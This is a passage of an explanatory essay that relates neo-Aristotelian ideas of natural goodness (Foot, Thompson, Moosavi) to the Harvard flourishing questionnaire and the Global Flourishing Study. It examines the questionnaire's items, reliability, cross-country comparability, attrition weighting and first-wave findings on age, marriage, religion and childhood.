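# Flourishing research as evidence about human nature and human good

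## What is a natural history of humans?

Neo-Aristotelian ethics is the view that virtues and vices are strengths and defects in living a human life, roughly as sharp eyes are a strength in an owl and shallow roots a defect in an oak. It descends from Aristotle, but the modern version goes back to a 1958 article by Elizabeth Anscombe. Its best-known statements are Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) and Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001), which takes much of its logical framework from Michael Thompson. These writers agree that nobody can judge a living thing sound or defective without some idea of how things of its kind live. Anyone who calls a person unjust therefore relies, knowingly or not, on a description of human life.

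Researchers have meanwhile been collecting descriptions of human lives on a very large scale. Since 2017, epidemiologists and psychologists around Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which Tyler VanderWeele leads, have used surveys to measure how well people are living. The most ambitious of these, the Global Flourishing Study, began in 2022 and 2023 with over 200,000 people in 22 countries and follows up with the same people every year. Whether philosophers can draw their description of humans from the results depends on what kind of description they need, and the kind they need is unusual.

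### Roots, owls and jellyfish

Foot liked to begin moral philosophy with plants. In *Philippa Foot*, an interview with Rick Lewis for *Philosophy Now*, Foot said that a river can be defective from the point of view of somebody who wants to irrigate a field, but nothing can be wrong with a river in its own right. An oak, however, needs deep, sturdy roots because it is a heavy tree, and an oak without them has something wrong with it whether or not anybody wants shade or timber. *Natural goodness* is Foot's name for the goodness a living thing has by having what its kind needs to live well. The opposite is a *natural defect*.

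The standard depends on the species. Owls hunt by night, so being unable to see in the dark is a defect in an owl but not in a human. Similarly, a gull has to pick out its own chick's call among thousands on a cliff face, but a human who can't do this doesn't have bad hearing.

Thompson uses the term *life form* for the kind of living thing an individual is, with its own way of living, such as oak, bobcat or human. *Apprehending Human Form* uses a story about a jellyfish expert to show that whether an individual is defective depends on its life form. On a distant reef, the expert finds a tiny jelly with stubby tentacles and what look like far too many mouths, and suspects that it is a cross jelly, a familiar species, stunted by pollution. Then more of them turn up, and later another reef full of them many miles south. The expert concludes that they are an unknown species and names it the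 umbrella jelly. The first specimen was sound all along, apart from perhaps a few broken tentacles, but the expert had judged it by the standard of the wrong life form.

The expert now starts a monograph, with sentences such as "the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles". Thompson calls general statements of this kind, familiar from nature documentaries and field guides, *natural-historical judgments*. A life form's *natural history* consists of all the true natural-historical judgments about it, which help to explain one another.

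### Neither all nor most

These sentences look like ordinary generalizations but work differently. Foot's example, borrowed from Anscombe, was "humans have 32 teeth". It can't mean that all humans do, since plenty have lost some. It can't mean that most do either, since Foot told Alex Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, that very few people have the full set. And "some humans have 32 teeth" is true but far too weak.

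Thompson gives the example of the umbrella jelly, whose egg would be described in a monograph as developing into a polyp and then into a medusa, the adult swimming stage. Each female lays hundreds of eggs, yet the population stays about the same size from one generation to the next, so nearly all the eggs must die. The description is still true of the life form, even though almost no individual egg develops that way. Similarly, the philosopher Parisa Moosavi writes in *Natural Goodness without Natural History* that "the bobcat has four legs" can stay true even if most bobcats lose a leg in an accident.

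Such a sentence does let us judge the exceptions to it, and the inference needs only two premises. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* (Lott, 2018) gives the example of an elephant called Annie. The Asian elephant has four legs; Annie is an Asian elephant and has three; so Annie is missing a leg, and is to that extent defective as an Asian elephant. If the first premise were only that most Asian elephants have four legs, it would follow that Annie is unusual, but not that she is defective.

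Counting can still be useful. The jellyfish expert learned that the first specimen was sound by meeting many others like it. In that case, frequency was good evidence about what the life form is, even though the monograph's judgments are not about frequency.

### Three conditions, tried on the bobcat

If neither "all" nor "most" will do, something else has to make a natural-historical judgment true. Moosavi draws the conditions out of Thompson's work. A statement of the form "the S is, has or does F" is a true natural-historical judgment about a life form S if and only if it meets all of these:

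1. *Genericity.* "The S is, has or does F" is a true generic, that is, a true general statement about a kind which tolerates exceptions.
2. *Teleology.* F is for the sake of some other characteristic of S, and some further characteristic of S is for the sake of F.
3. *Independence.* These statements about what is for the sake of what would be true even if nobody had ever made them, or made any other judgment about S.

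"The bobcat hunts at dawn and dusk" is a true generic, and a bobcat that hunts at noon doesn't refute it. "Minnesota winters are cold" is also a true generic, but a mild winter in Minnesota isn't a defective winter. So being a true generic can't be enough to make a statement part of a natural history.

Teleology adds the connections between traits. The bobcat hunts at dawn and dusk in order to stalk its prey with stealth, and it has sharp eyesight in order to hunt at dawn and dusk. Here "in order to" means that stealthy stalking depends on hunting at those hours, not that the bobcat plans anything. A trait belongs in the natural history only if it serves another trait and is served by one. Moosavi adds that the linked traits must themselves be goods in the animal's life. Consider a domestic sheep that grows so much wool that it overheats unless somebody shears it. "The sheep has short wool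 in summer" may well be true of the breed, and short wool helps the sheep. But no other characteristic of the sheep exists for the sake of short summer wool, so the sentence doesn't belong in the natural history, and an unshorn sheep is badly off without being defective.

The independence requirement excludes machines. Cars have carburetors in order to burn fuel, but only because people designed them for that purpose. Bobcats would hunt at dusk for the same reason they do now even if no human had ever seen one.

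Foot compared two birds to separate the generalities that matter from those that don't. Peacocks have bright tails, and blue tits have a blue spot on the head. The two statements have the same grammatical form, but a peacock needs its tail to get a mate, so a peacock with a drab tail has a defect. As far as Foot knew, the spot does nothing for the tit, so a tit without one would be "an oddity, a rarity, but not a defect". For plants and animals, Foot's test was whether a feature plays a part in development, self-maintenance or reproduction. If ornithologists found that blue tits choose their mates by the spot, then by this test a tit without one would also have a defect.

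A trait is judged by its role in the life of the species, not by its benefit in a particular case. Levy (2009) notes that for Foot a slow deer is defective even on the day when the swift deer is the one that runs into a trap. The benefit also need not go to the animal itself. A bee stings for the sake of the hive, and a lioness that neglects her cubs is defective however comfortable she is. Lott thinks readers miss Foot's point when they conclude that being a good specimen is just something that usually benefits the animal. On Lott's reading, the connection between being a good deer and faring well is conceptual, because what benefits a deer just is whatever lets it carry on the life of a deer, and its legs are part of that. Counting how many swift deer get trapped therefore could not strengthen or weaken the connection.

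Moosavi sets out the conditions in order to attack the account built on them, using a goat that the morphologist E. J. Slijper described in 1942. It was born without forelimbs and learned to hop on its hind legs, developing a curved spine, enlarged hind limbs and an unusually thick neck. By the natural history of goats, goats have four legs, so this one was defective. Its curved spine was also a defect, even though it helped the goat move around. A defender might propose a sub-kind, the two-legged goat, with its own natural history, but Moosavi answers that a single animal gives no grounds for one. The objection has some force for humans too, since somebody may live well in a way that hardly anyone else does.

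### From oaks to justice

Human beings eat, grow and reproduce as other animals do, and a medical textbook could cover much of their natural history. The ethical part comes from how they do these things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), Hursthouse gives human life four ends: survival, reproduction, characteristic enjoyment with freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. Other social animals have much the same ends. Wolves pursue them by hunting in packs, so a wolf that hunts alone is defective in that respect. Humans use practical reason, which means acting on what they take to be reasons. Foot's example was a small child learning to say "so", as in "it's hot, so I won't touch it" or "it's high up, so I might fall". A person who never learned this could perhaps follow orders, but would lack the means humans use to survive.

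If reasoning about what to do is part of how humans live, then humans can do it well or badly, as they can see well or badly. Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* describes goodness of the will as one natural goodness among others, alongside good sight and good memory. For Foot, vice is a defect of the will. It doesn't follow that a good human being is one who survives and reproduces. Foot said that someone who lived to old age and had children but had no happiness would have lived a wretched life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) quotes her as saying that inability to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but that the choice not to have children isn't therefore defective.

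Laid out in steps, and a little simplified, the argument for justice runs like this:

1. If the members of a life form need a trait in order to live in their characteristic way, then the trait is naturally good in them and its lack is a natural defect.
2. *How humans live:* human beings live by practical reason and by cooperation. They feed themselves, bring up children and protect one another through joint undertakings, in which each person relies on others to keep their word.
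3. Human beings can't live in that way without justice, a settled readiness to keep faith with others and respect their rights even when cheating would pay.
4. So justice is naturally good in human beings and injustice is a natural defect.
5. Justice and injustice belong to the will, to what a person treats as a reason for acting, and a natural good or defect of the will is a virtue or a vice.
6. So justice is a virtue and injustice is a vice.

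On this argument, humans need justice the way oaks need deep roots. A similar argument for benevolence would rest mainly on how long children are helpless and how often adults fall ill.

Premise 2 needs the most scrutiny. It must be a natural-historical judgment, so the existence of thieves and hermits doesn't refute it, and a finding that most people cooperate wouldn't establish it. The independence condition also fits it less well than it fits the bobcat. People can't make promises without having the idea of a promise, and Thompson himself holds that practical knowledge of this sort helps to make human life what it is.

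Much of the dispute about justice is about this premise and the next. Thompson points out that Callicles, the character in Plato who thinks justice is a mere convention, could readily accept the first premise. But Callicles pictures human life differently, and sees the just person as a sort of bonsai, whose upbringing has bent it out of its natural shape. Thompson also grants that Callicles might be right about Martians, because justice might not be a virtue in them if they got on with one another in some quite different way.

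It also doesn't follow from the argument that being just will benefit the just person. Foot returned several times to a farm boy from the Sudetenland whom the Nazis condemned to death because he refused to join the SS. Foot thought he chose rationally, even though he lost everything by it. She couldn't work out what this implies about virtue and happiness, and told Lewis, "I'm stuck."

A critic can also offer rival premises about how humans live. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral naturalism lists some: humans fight ideological wars, wreck their environment, and care mainly for a small circle of family and friends. The usual reply is that such conduct isn't characteristic in the relevant sense, because a person who reasons well wouldn't act that way. This defends the virtues, but if the description of human life already includes a view of what good reasoning recommends, using it to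 show that justice is good looks circular. Moosavi accepts part of this charge. On her reading, the theory starts from an already evaluative picture of human life and shows that judging people has the same structure as judging oaks. It was never meant to derive virtue from neutral facts.

Neo-Aristotelians disagree about how much science can contribute to a natural history of humans. Thompson thinks humans know some of their own natural history from within, just as they know that they are hungry, or what they are doing, without observing themselves. A Martian would have to learn the same facts by observation, "from sideways on". An AI is a natural candidate for the inquiry because it can work through far more testimony and survey data than any person could and because, not being human, it seems to be in roughly the same position as Thompson's Martian.

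The premise about how humans live isn't a claim about most people, so can surveys establish it, or at least support it? And is the answer already built into the surveys? The Harvard group's questionnaire includes character among its six areas of life, so the group had decided that good character is part of living well before anyone filled it in.

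## How do researchers measure flourishing?

VanderWeele included character in the questionnaire because he thought earlier measures of well-being had missed it. Most of them asked only about states of mind. He pointed out in *On the promotion of human flourishing* (2017) that somebody can feel satisfied with life and yet be depraved, have no real relationships or depend entirely on narcotics. Few people would call that flourishing, so a measure of it had to cover more than how people feel.

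### From a definition to twelve questions

VanderWeele's working definition of flourishing is a state in which "all aspects of a person's life are good". A later version adds that the contexts of the person's life, such as their community and environment, must be good too. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relative attainment" of this state, because nobody reaches it completely and a person can be close to it in some respects and far from it in others.

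Nobody could list all aspects of a life, let alone ask about them, so VanderWeele needed a way to choose. He proposed two criteria for including a domain, or area of life, in a survey:

- Nearly everyone desires it.
- People generally see it as an end in itself, and don't want it merely as a means to something else.

VanderWeele proposes two criteria for a domain of flourishing: people generally want it, and they want it as an end. In his view, happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships meet both. *Human Flourishing*, his introduction to the framework, reports that most people in most countries rate all five as very important, which is some evidence that people want them. The claim that people want them as ends rests on argument, and a critic could say that both criteria already contain a view of what makes a life good.

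Financial security doesn't meet the second criterion, since people mostly want money for what it gets them. VanderWeele added it as an optional sixth domain because a flourishing life ought to last, and people who can't pay their rent may lose their good health and friendships. The questionnaire therefore has a ten-question version without financial security and a twelve-question version with it. *A brief measure of complete subjective well-being in Germany*, a validation study, recommends the shorter version for surveys that already ask about money.

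VanderWeele also reaches much the same list from a description of human beings. Flourishing, on this approach, is a living thing "being and functioning well", so we need to know what sort of living thing a human is. Humans have bodies, feelings, reason, a will and social ties, and doing well in these respects means having health, happiness, meaning, character and relationships, respectively. The method resembles Foot's and Thompson's. Humans are also political and spiritual in this description, but the twelve questions cover neither aspect. VanderWeele leaves out spiritual well-being, which many people consider the most important part of life, because religious traditions understand it so differently.

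The questions also drop the contexts that the definition includes. VanderWeele and colleagues explain that cultures agree more about what is good for an individual than about what makes a good community or government. By their own definition, then, the questionnaire covers only the individual part of flourishing. These are the questions, two of them slightly shortened, each with a scale from 0 to 10:

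| | Domain | Question or statement | 0 means | 10 means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happiness | Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days? | Not satisfied at all | Completely satisfied |
| 2 | Happiness | In general, how happy or unhappy do you usually feel? | Extremely unhappy | Extremely happy |
| 3 | Health | In general, how would you rate your physical health? | Poor | Excellent |
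| 4 | Health | How would you rate your overall mental health? | Poor | Excellent |
| 5 | Meaning | To what extent do you feel the things you do in your life are worthwhile? | Not at all worthwhile | Completely worthwhile |
| 6 | Meaning | I understand my purpose in life. | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| 7 | Character | I always act to promote good, even in difficult and challenging situations. | Not true of me | Completely true of me |
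| 8 | Character | I am always able to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. | Not true of me | Completely true of me |
| 9 | Relationships | I am content with my friendships and relationships. | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| 10 | Relationships | My relationships are as satisfying as I would want them to be. | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| 11 | Financial security | How often do you worry about being able to meet normal monthly living expenses? | Worry all of the time | Do not ever worry |
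| 12 | Financial security | How often do you worry about safety, food or housing? | Worry all of the time | Do not ever worry |

VanderWeele took his questions on life satisfaction, happiness, health and worthwhile activities from surveys that national statisticians and the OECD already used, and the two on relationships from a British campaign against loneliness. The character questions were new because he could find almost no short, general measure of virtue to borrow.

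VanderWeele based the two character questions in his flourishing measure on the four cardinal virtues. Question 7 covers prudence and justice, and question 8 covers fortitude and temperance. Justice, the virtue in the argument about how humans live, therefore shares a single question with prudence. That question asks about promoting good, whereas the argument was about keeping faith with people and respecting their rights even when cheating would be advantageous. Someone who breaks promises for the greater good could honestly give the top answer of 10. People also may not be reliable judges of their own virtue.

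### One respondent, and another with the same score

Suppose someone answers the twelve questions in order with 7, 8, 6, 7, 8, 5, 9, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 4. The first ten answers add up to 69, so the flourishing score without financial security is 6.9. The last two bring the total to 76, so the score with financial security is 6.33. Averaging the pairs gives 7.5 for happiness, 6.5 for health, 6.5 for meaning, 7.5 for character, 6.5 for relationships and 3.5 for financial security. The domain averages show that this person's trouble is money, which isn't clear from the 6.33 alone.

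Every answer has the same weight, so changing any one of the ten by a point changes the shorter score by a tenth of a point. VanderWeele chose equal weights because there was no clear way to weight the domains, but conceded that this isn't entirely adequate. Money, for example, probably matters more to people below the poverty line than to people well above it.

Equal weighting also lets a good answer in one domain make up for a bad one in any other. A second respondent could answer 9 to all four questions on happiness and health, 8 to the four on meaning and relationships, and 1 and 0 to the two on character, and again total 69 and score 6.9. But VanderWeele holds that good character is what makes happiness and meaning genuinely good, and that a contented mafia boss isn't truly flourishing. In an average, bad character lowers the mafia boss's score by at most two points out of ten and doesn't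 reduce what his other answers contribute.

A flourishing score can also be too low. VanderWeele grants that someone who accepts suffering to help others may get a lower score without flourishing any less. Foot's farm boy, who died because he refused to join the SS, would presumably have scored badly in his last weeks.

In practice the weights aren't quite equal either. In a sample of Americans in *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* (Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele, 2019), life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.75 with happiness and 0.72 with finding one's activities worthwhile, but only 0.29 and 0.27 with the two character questions. (A correlation of 0 means that two answers have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.) *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index*, a survey of 1,217 adults, likewise found that happiness,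 mental health and meaning clustered closely. Answers that rise and fall together have more influence on who gets a high average score, so character probably has rather less than a fifth of the influence on the short version, even though it makes up a fifth of the questions.

VanderWeele, who helped make the questionnaire, calls it a "crude assessment" and recommends reporting the domains separately. In the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, scores for happiness, health and financial security fell far more than those for meaning, character and relationships. A single average would have obscured the difference.

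### Longer and shorter rivals

Psychologists also had Carol Ryff's scales of psychological well-being, which date from 1989. They cover self-acceptance, autonomy, personal growth, purpose in life, mastery of one's environment and positive relations with others, with several questions on each. *Japanese version of the 42-item psychological well-being scale (PWBS-42)* tested a version with 42 questions in total. Martin Seligman's PERMA model is named for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Neither Ryff's scales nor PERMA has a domain for physical health or moral virtue.

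Ryff's approach still has a good deal in common with Aristotle's. Haybron (2016), in *The Philosophical Basis of Eudaimonic Psychology*, argues that measures like hers make most sense if well-being consists in fulfilling one's nature. But a person's nature could mean their individual makeup or the norms of their species, and Haybron treats these as rival options. Neo-Aristotelians need it to mean the norms of the species. A scale for self-acceptance or personal growth can work on either reading, so good results from one won't show which reading is right.

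The shortest alternative is to ask only question 1. VanderWeele had some sympathy for it as a summary of psychological well-being, because it lets people weigh the parts of their lives for themselves. Someone who thinks too much self-acceptance gets in the way of becoming a better person, for example, can leave it out. But he objected that a depraved person can also be satisfied.

Researchers have openly disagreed about how short a measure of flourishing can be. In 2018 the Harvard group and its colleagues held a workshop that led to recommendations on which measures to use for which purposes, including very brief ones for surveys with little room. According to *How to Measure Well-Being* (VanderWeele, 2021), Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch objected that brief measures, and perhaps single questions most of all, trivialize the field. Defenders of brief measures replied that they are better than none,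 since what researchers measure shapes what people discuss and what governments aim for. This is a fair answer for a national survey that can spare only one or two questions, but a weaker one if the results are to serve as evidence about what human flourishing is, because then the aspects a short measure omits matter as much as those it includes.

Others argue that single questions are better for policy, because a single answer is easier to interpret than an average. The usual choice is Cantril's ladder, which asks people to imagine a ladder from the worst possible life for them, at 0, to the best possible, at 10, and say which step they are on. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by it. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) compared the ladder with a life satisfaction question, using data on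 197,036 people from the Global Flourishing Study. In all 22 countries, life satisfaction had a higher average correlation with the other eleven questions on VanderWeele's list, by margins from 0.026 in Israel to 0.130 in the Philippines.

Life satisfaction also correlated more strongly than the ladder with the financial questions in 14 of the 22 countries. The researchers had expected the opposite, since earlier research suggested that the ladder makes people think about wealth and status.

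Padgett and colleagues conclude that life satisfaction should replace the ladder as the main single question, which would probably shift attention from countries like Sweden towards countries like Indonesia and the Philippines. Their result shows that life satisfaction is the better summary of this questionnaire, but it is a better summary of flourishing only if the questionnaire measures flourishing well. Neither question correlates strongly with character, the domain that VanderWeele thought earlier measures had missed. The average correlations are 0.30 for life satisfaction and 0.26 for the ladder.

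The same paper reports that, at four points during the twelve questions, the survey reminded people of the ladder and told them to treat the top as the best possible state "that you would want". So respondents in the Global Flourishing Study were judging their lives partly by what they wanted, unlike Thompson's jellyfish expert, who judged a specimen by how its life form lives. Somebody who wants very little could therefore score very high.

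### Do the answers hang together?

The usual first check on a questionnaire is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far people's answers to its questions move together. In its simplest form it depends on the number of questions, *k*, and the average correlation between pairs of them, *r*:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Researchers usually accept a reliability of 0.7 or higher. For the ten-question version of the questionnaire, VanderWeele and colleagues report values from 0.76 in Egypt to 0.96 in Hong Kong, so it meets that standard in every place they studied.

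The formula shows that a respectable alpha can mean little. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* (Zambelli, Tse and colleagues, 2025) reports an average correlation among all twelve questions of 0.22 in Egypt and 0.67 in Hong Kong. With *k* = 12, the formula gives alphas of about 0.77 and 0.96, almost exactly the published figures for the longer version. Egypt's answers are only loosely correlated, and its alpha is respectable largely because there are twelve questions. Two questions with the same correlation would have an alpha of 0.36.

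A high alpha isn't clearly a good sign either. It shows that the answers are far from random, but not that they are about flourishing, and people who get bored and answer 7 to everything push it up. VanderWeele and colleagues also describe the questionnaire as an index rather than a scale. An index adds up different things, as a price index adds up bread and rent, while the questions on a scale are all supposed to be signs of one underlying quantity. If health and character are different parts of a good life, a person could have one without much of the other, so a weak correlation between them wouldn't be a flaw in the questionnaire.

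Zambelli and colleagues also studied how the links between answers differ across countries. They estimated the link between each pair of answers after adjusting for the other ten, and found that a model with a separate pattern for every country fitted the data better than a single shared one. Nearly all the links were positive, as one would expect if the questions all measure parts of living well. Their strength varied between countries, most of all for the link between mental health and life satisfaction. In Poland, people who rated their mental health highly also tended to be more satisfied with life, even after adjusting for their other answers. In Kenya and South Africa, that link disappeared. It may be that mental health matters less to a satisfying life in Kenya, or that Kenyans and Poles understand the question differently. Zambelli and colleagues consider both explanations possible.

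### Is a 6 in Japan a 6 in Indonesia?

When the financial questions are left out, Indonesia has the highest average score of the 22 countries (8.47) and Japan has the lowest (5.93). To interpret this difference, we need to know whether people in the two countries use the numbers in the same way.

Statisticians call this *measurement invariance* and test for it in stages. They check that the same questions group together in each country, and then that a given improvement in, say, health raises people's answers by the same amount. The most demanding stage requires that equally healthy people give the same answer on average, wherever they live. Scores that pass the earlier stages but fail this one are like temperatures in Celsius and Kelvin. Both scales show the same change from yesterday to today, because their degrees are the same size, but comparing a Celsius reading in one city with a Kelvin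 reading in another would make the second city seem far hotter than it is.

Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues ran these tests on nearly 9,000 people, who were customers of a financial institution in the United States and garment workers in China, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Mexico. The questions grouped in the same way in each country, and answers rose by the same amount as the quality being measured increased. The last test, which requires equal starting points, failed: people with the same level of that quality did not give the same answers in every country. Requiring equal starting points lowered a standard measure of fit by 0.029 for the ten-question version, more than the 0.01 allowed. The model fitted acceptably again only after the researchers let the starting points differ for questions on health, meaning and character. People in some countries seem to agree more readily with those questions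 without having better health, more meaning or better character.

The researchers still thought comparing averages was justified, with some caution, and described the questionnaire as culturally universal. That seems generous, since the three domains with the problem make up half the longer questionnaire and include character.

The health results are another reason to be careful. The Cambodian workers rated their health about 1.6 points higher than the Americans rated theirs, though healthy life expectancy at 60 was 10.5 years in Cambodia and 18.1 in the United States. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Cambodians were 25 on average and the Americans 46, and weighting by age can only partly correct for that. But it's hard to believe the ratings meant the same thing in both countries.

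A preprint, *Evaluating measurement (non)-invariance of the Secure Flourishing Index*, uses the Global Flourishing Study's own data on 124,993 people in 23 countries to look for the sources of the mismatch.

People with equally good lives could get different scores for several reasons, including translation. Gallup, which collected the data, had the translations reviewed and pretested, and interviewers asked 116 people across the 22 countries how they understood some of the questions. Zambelli and colleagues describe people's understanding as broadly comparable, with some variation between countries. However, about five people per country is enough to reveal obvious mistakes but too few to detect subtle differences in meaning.

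The survey method also varied. Some people answered an interviewer and others filled in an online form, and people may well describe their lives more favorably to an interviewer. VanderWeele and colleagues list differences in survey method and time of year among their reasons for caution.

Response style, a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, may distort Japanese scores in particular. *Understanding the Connection Among Ikigai, Well-Being, and Home Robot Acceptance*, a study of older Japanese adults, found much lower well-being scores than an earlier American study had, and attributed the difference mainly to response style. Japanese respondents tend to choose the middle of a scale or to answer negatively, while Americans tend to agree and to give answers that make a good impression.

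VanderWeele and colleagues reply that a preference for middle answers can't fully explain Japan's low scores, because Japan also scores low on questions with only two possible answers. A strong preference for the middle should also bunch Japanese scores together, yet their spread is the fourth widest of the 22 countries. Some of that spread arises because Japanese people's answers to different questions are closely correlated, which makes their average scores vary more. Japan also comes last on whether people gave to charity or helped a stranger in the past month, and questions about what people did leave less room for response style.

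But a habit of answering negatively can still distort a question with only two answers. Of the study's 47 indicators, Japan comes last on about twenty, including gratitude, hope, friendship and self-rated physical health, even though its people are among the longest-lived in the world. Its best results are mostly on anxiety, pain, distress and discrimination, where saying no counts as doing well. We would expect this pattern from people who are reluctant to say that things are going either very well or very badly.

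The financial questions are also about something bad, but they don't fit this as neatly. Calculated from the averages with and without these questions, Japan's financial security score is about 5.7 and Indonesia's is about 6.2, though Japan is far richer. So Japanese respondents don't seem to deny worries about money.

Some of the gap of two and a half points is probably real, then, but nobody knows how much. *Patterns of national flourishing* (2026) found that about 86% of countries kept the same profile of well-being from one wave to another, so the differences between countries aren't just noise. But a national habit of answering modestly would be just as stable as a real difference in happiness, so repeating the survey won't show how much of the gap is real.

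Comparisons within a country are safer, because people there mostly share a language and a way of taking the survey. The study of older Japanese adults suggests this too, since two pairs of its scales were related in much the same way in Japan as in the United States, despite the large gap in raw scores. VanderWeele and colleagues ask readers not to treat their list of country averages as rankings. They estimate how scores vary with age, marriage or childhood experience separately in each country before combining the estimates, so the results don't depend on a 6 in Japan meaning the same as a 6 in Indonesia.

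## What has the Global Flourishing Study found?

The study surveyed enough people in each country to compare them with one another. For the first wave, mostly in 2023, Gallup surveyed 202,898 adults in 22 countries, from 1,473 in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States. About 5,000 people in mainland China joined in early 2024, bringing the total to 207,919. Gallup designed each sample to be roughly representative of the country's adults. The data from the first two waves have been free for anyone to download since April 2026, according to Baylor University's *Waves 1 and 2 of the Global Flourishing Study Are Now Open* (2026).

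The countries aren't a random sample of the world. The researchers chose them to cover as many people as possible, include a range of cultures and religions, and work where Gallup could already run surveys. With China, the countries contain nearly two-thirds of humanity, but none is a low-income country. People in these countries are probably also doing a little better than average. In Gallup's separate World Poll, the average answer to the ladder question is 5.91 in the 22 countries and 5.60 in all 142 countries polled.

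### Who stayed and who left

Anyone who first answered by telephone has to answer by telephone in later waves too. The average gap between the first two waves was about 14 months, but it was 8 months in China and 19 in Australia. In Israel, some people answered the first survey before the war that began on October 7, 2023, and others afterwards.

Many participants missed later waves. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort update*, report that 62.0% of the original participants took part in wave 2 and 53.6% in wave 3. Wave 3 participation was 85.3% in China but 12.9% in Hong Kong, where 390 of 3,012 people remained. Some people who skipped wave 2 came back a year later, but only 46.5% of the original sample took part in all three waves. In some places, return rates varied widely with survey method. In Israel, 82% of the people surveyed by telephone returned for wave 2, compared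 with 27% of those surveyed online.

People who left the study before wave 2 were 40.5 years old on average, while those who stayed were 49.0. Leavers were also more likely to be single, to be unemployed, to live in a large city and to have had at most eight years of schooling. Their flourishing scores had been only slightly lower, at 7.06 against 7.16.

Researchers try to correct for these losses by weighting. They estimate each person's chance of answering again from what they know about that person, then give more weight to those who were less likely to return but did. If young single men in some country had a one in three chance of returning, each one who did would count as three people.

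Weighting works reasonably well, though not perfectly, for characteristics the researchers measured. Even after weighting, the share of participants with at least 16 years of education rose from 21.0% to 25.7% between the waves. The average age of American participants rose by three and a half years in about 16 months.

Weighting can't correct for dropout that depends on something the researchers don't know. Suppose two people gave identical answers in 2023, and then one of them went through a terrible divorce and stopped answering surveys. The other person now stands in for both, so the country looks happier than it is. Weighting is only safe if this doesn't happen, or in technical terms, if the data are *missing at random* given what the researchers know. Padgett and colleagues call that assumption difficult to meet, and the data can't prove it.

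For their main analyses of the second wave, the researchers instead use a statistical model to predict each person's missing answers from everything that person reported in wave 1, and they repeat this 20 times to reflect the uncertainty. But this method relies on the same assumption, and in Hong Kong more than three-quarters of the wave 2 answers are predictions.

### Who scores higher

The first wave doesn't have the problem of people leaving, since it happened before anyone could. VanderWeele and colleagues report these average flourishing scores across the countries, with the two questions on financial security included:

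| Group | Average score | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | 7.05 | 5.68 to 8.07 |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 7.05 | 5.46 to 8.15 |
| Aged 80 or older | 7.36 | 6.16 to 8.10 |
| Married | 7.34 | 6.19 to 8.16 |
| Never married | 6.92 | 5.17 to 7.95 |
| Divorced | 6.85 | 5.60 to 7.81 |
| Employed | 7.20 | 5.75 to 8.03 |
| Unemployed and looking for work | 6.51 | 4.40 to 7.74 |
| Attends religious services more than weekly | 7.67 | 6.76 to 8.98 |
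| Attends weekly | 7.42 | 6.58 to 8.08 |
| Never attends | 6.86 | 5.72 to 8.00 |

A *prediction interval* is the range in which the average for one more country of this sort would probably fall. For people who never attend services, it runs from 5.72 to 8.00, which reflects how much countries differ from one another. The more familiar confidence interval is narrower, at 6.65 to 7.07, and reflects how precisely the researchers know the average across countries. Strictly, the prediction interval applies to a country drawn at random from the same pool as the 22, but the 22 were not drawn at random.

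In each of the 22 countries, people who attend religious services more than weekly had a higher average score than people who never attend. The intervals for the two groups overlap because scores in both groups vary by country. Indonesians score high and Japanese people score low whether or not they attend services.

The researchers were surprised to find that flourishing scores are flat from age 18 to about 50 and then rise. Earlier studies, mostly of life satisfaction, had found a U shape with its low point in middle age. The difference comes partly from which measures are averaged. Life satisfaction still dips somewhat in midlife, and self-rated physical health gets worse with age, but older people report more meaning, more willingness to promote good and less financial worry. Without the financial questions, scores rise less steeply with age.

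A single survey also can't distinguish the effect of getting older from the effect of belonging to a certain generation. Today's 20-year-olds may do better as they age, or their generation may still be doing worse at 60. *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, 2025) identifies the struggles of young people as one of the main concerns, but only later waves of the survey can show which explanation is right.

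Work and marriage are associated with flourishing in the ways we would expect from earlier research. Unemployed people score 0.69 points lower than employees. Men and women differ by less than 0.1 points overall, but women score 0.26 points higher than men in Japan and 0.39 points lower in Brazil.

Flourishing scores rise with each step up in religious attendance, and the gap between the lowest and highest attendance groups is 0.81. Attenders report slightly more pain and suffering than others, but most other outcomes look better for them. These figures don't adjust for other differences between the groups. Attenders may also be older, for example, or more often married.

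### What adults recall of childhood

The researchers also asked adults about their childhoods, with some questions about when they were around age 12. They ran one regression for each country that included all of the childhood answers, age and gender. Each result estimates how much adult scores differ with one aspect of childhood when the others are the same.

Fourteen percent of participants said that someone physically or sexually abused them when they were growing up, and their scores were 0.34 points lower. Participants who had felt like outsiders in their own families scored 0.26 points lower. Good relationships with one's mother and father were associated with scores 0.18 and 0.12 points higher, respectively. Participants who attended religious services at least weekly at age 12 scored 0.27 points higher than those who never did.

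The largest difference is for health. People who recall excellent health as children score 0.46 higher than people who recall good health. People whose parents divorced are estimated to score only 0.07 lower, and the confidence interval includes zero.

These differences are modest on a scale from 0 to 10. The figure for abuse, 0.34, is a bit smaller than the gap between married and never-married adults. It may understate the harm, because abuse by a parent usually damages the child's relationship with that parent, and the regression compares people whose relationships with their parents were equally good or bad. The figure therefore excludes any harm that abuse does through those relationships.

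An average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. In the United States and Argentina, people whose families struggled for money report more meaning in life than others, but not more flourishing overall. Adults who suffered abuse volunteer and help strangers more often than others.

### Near-universal and local patterns

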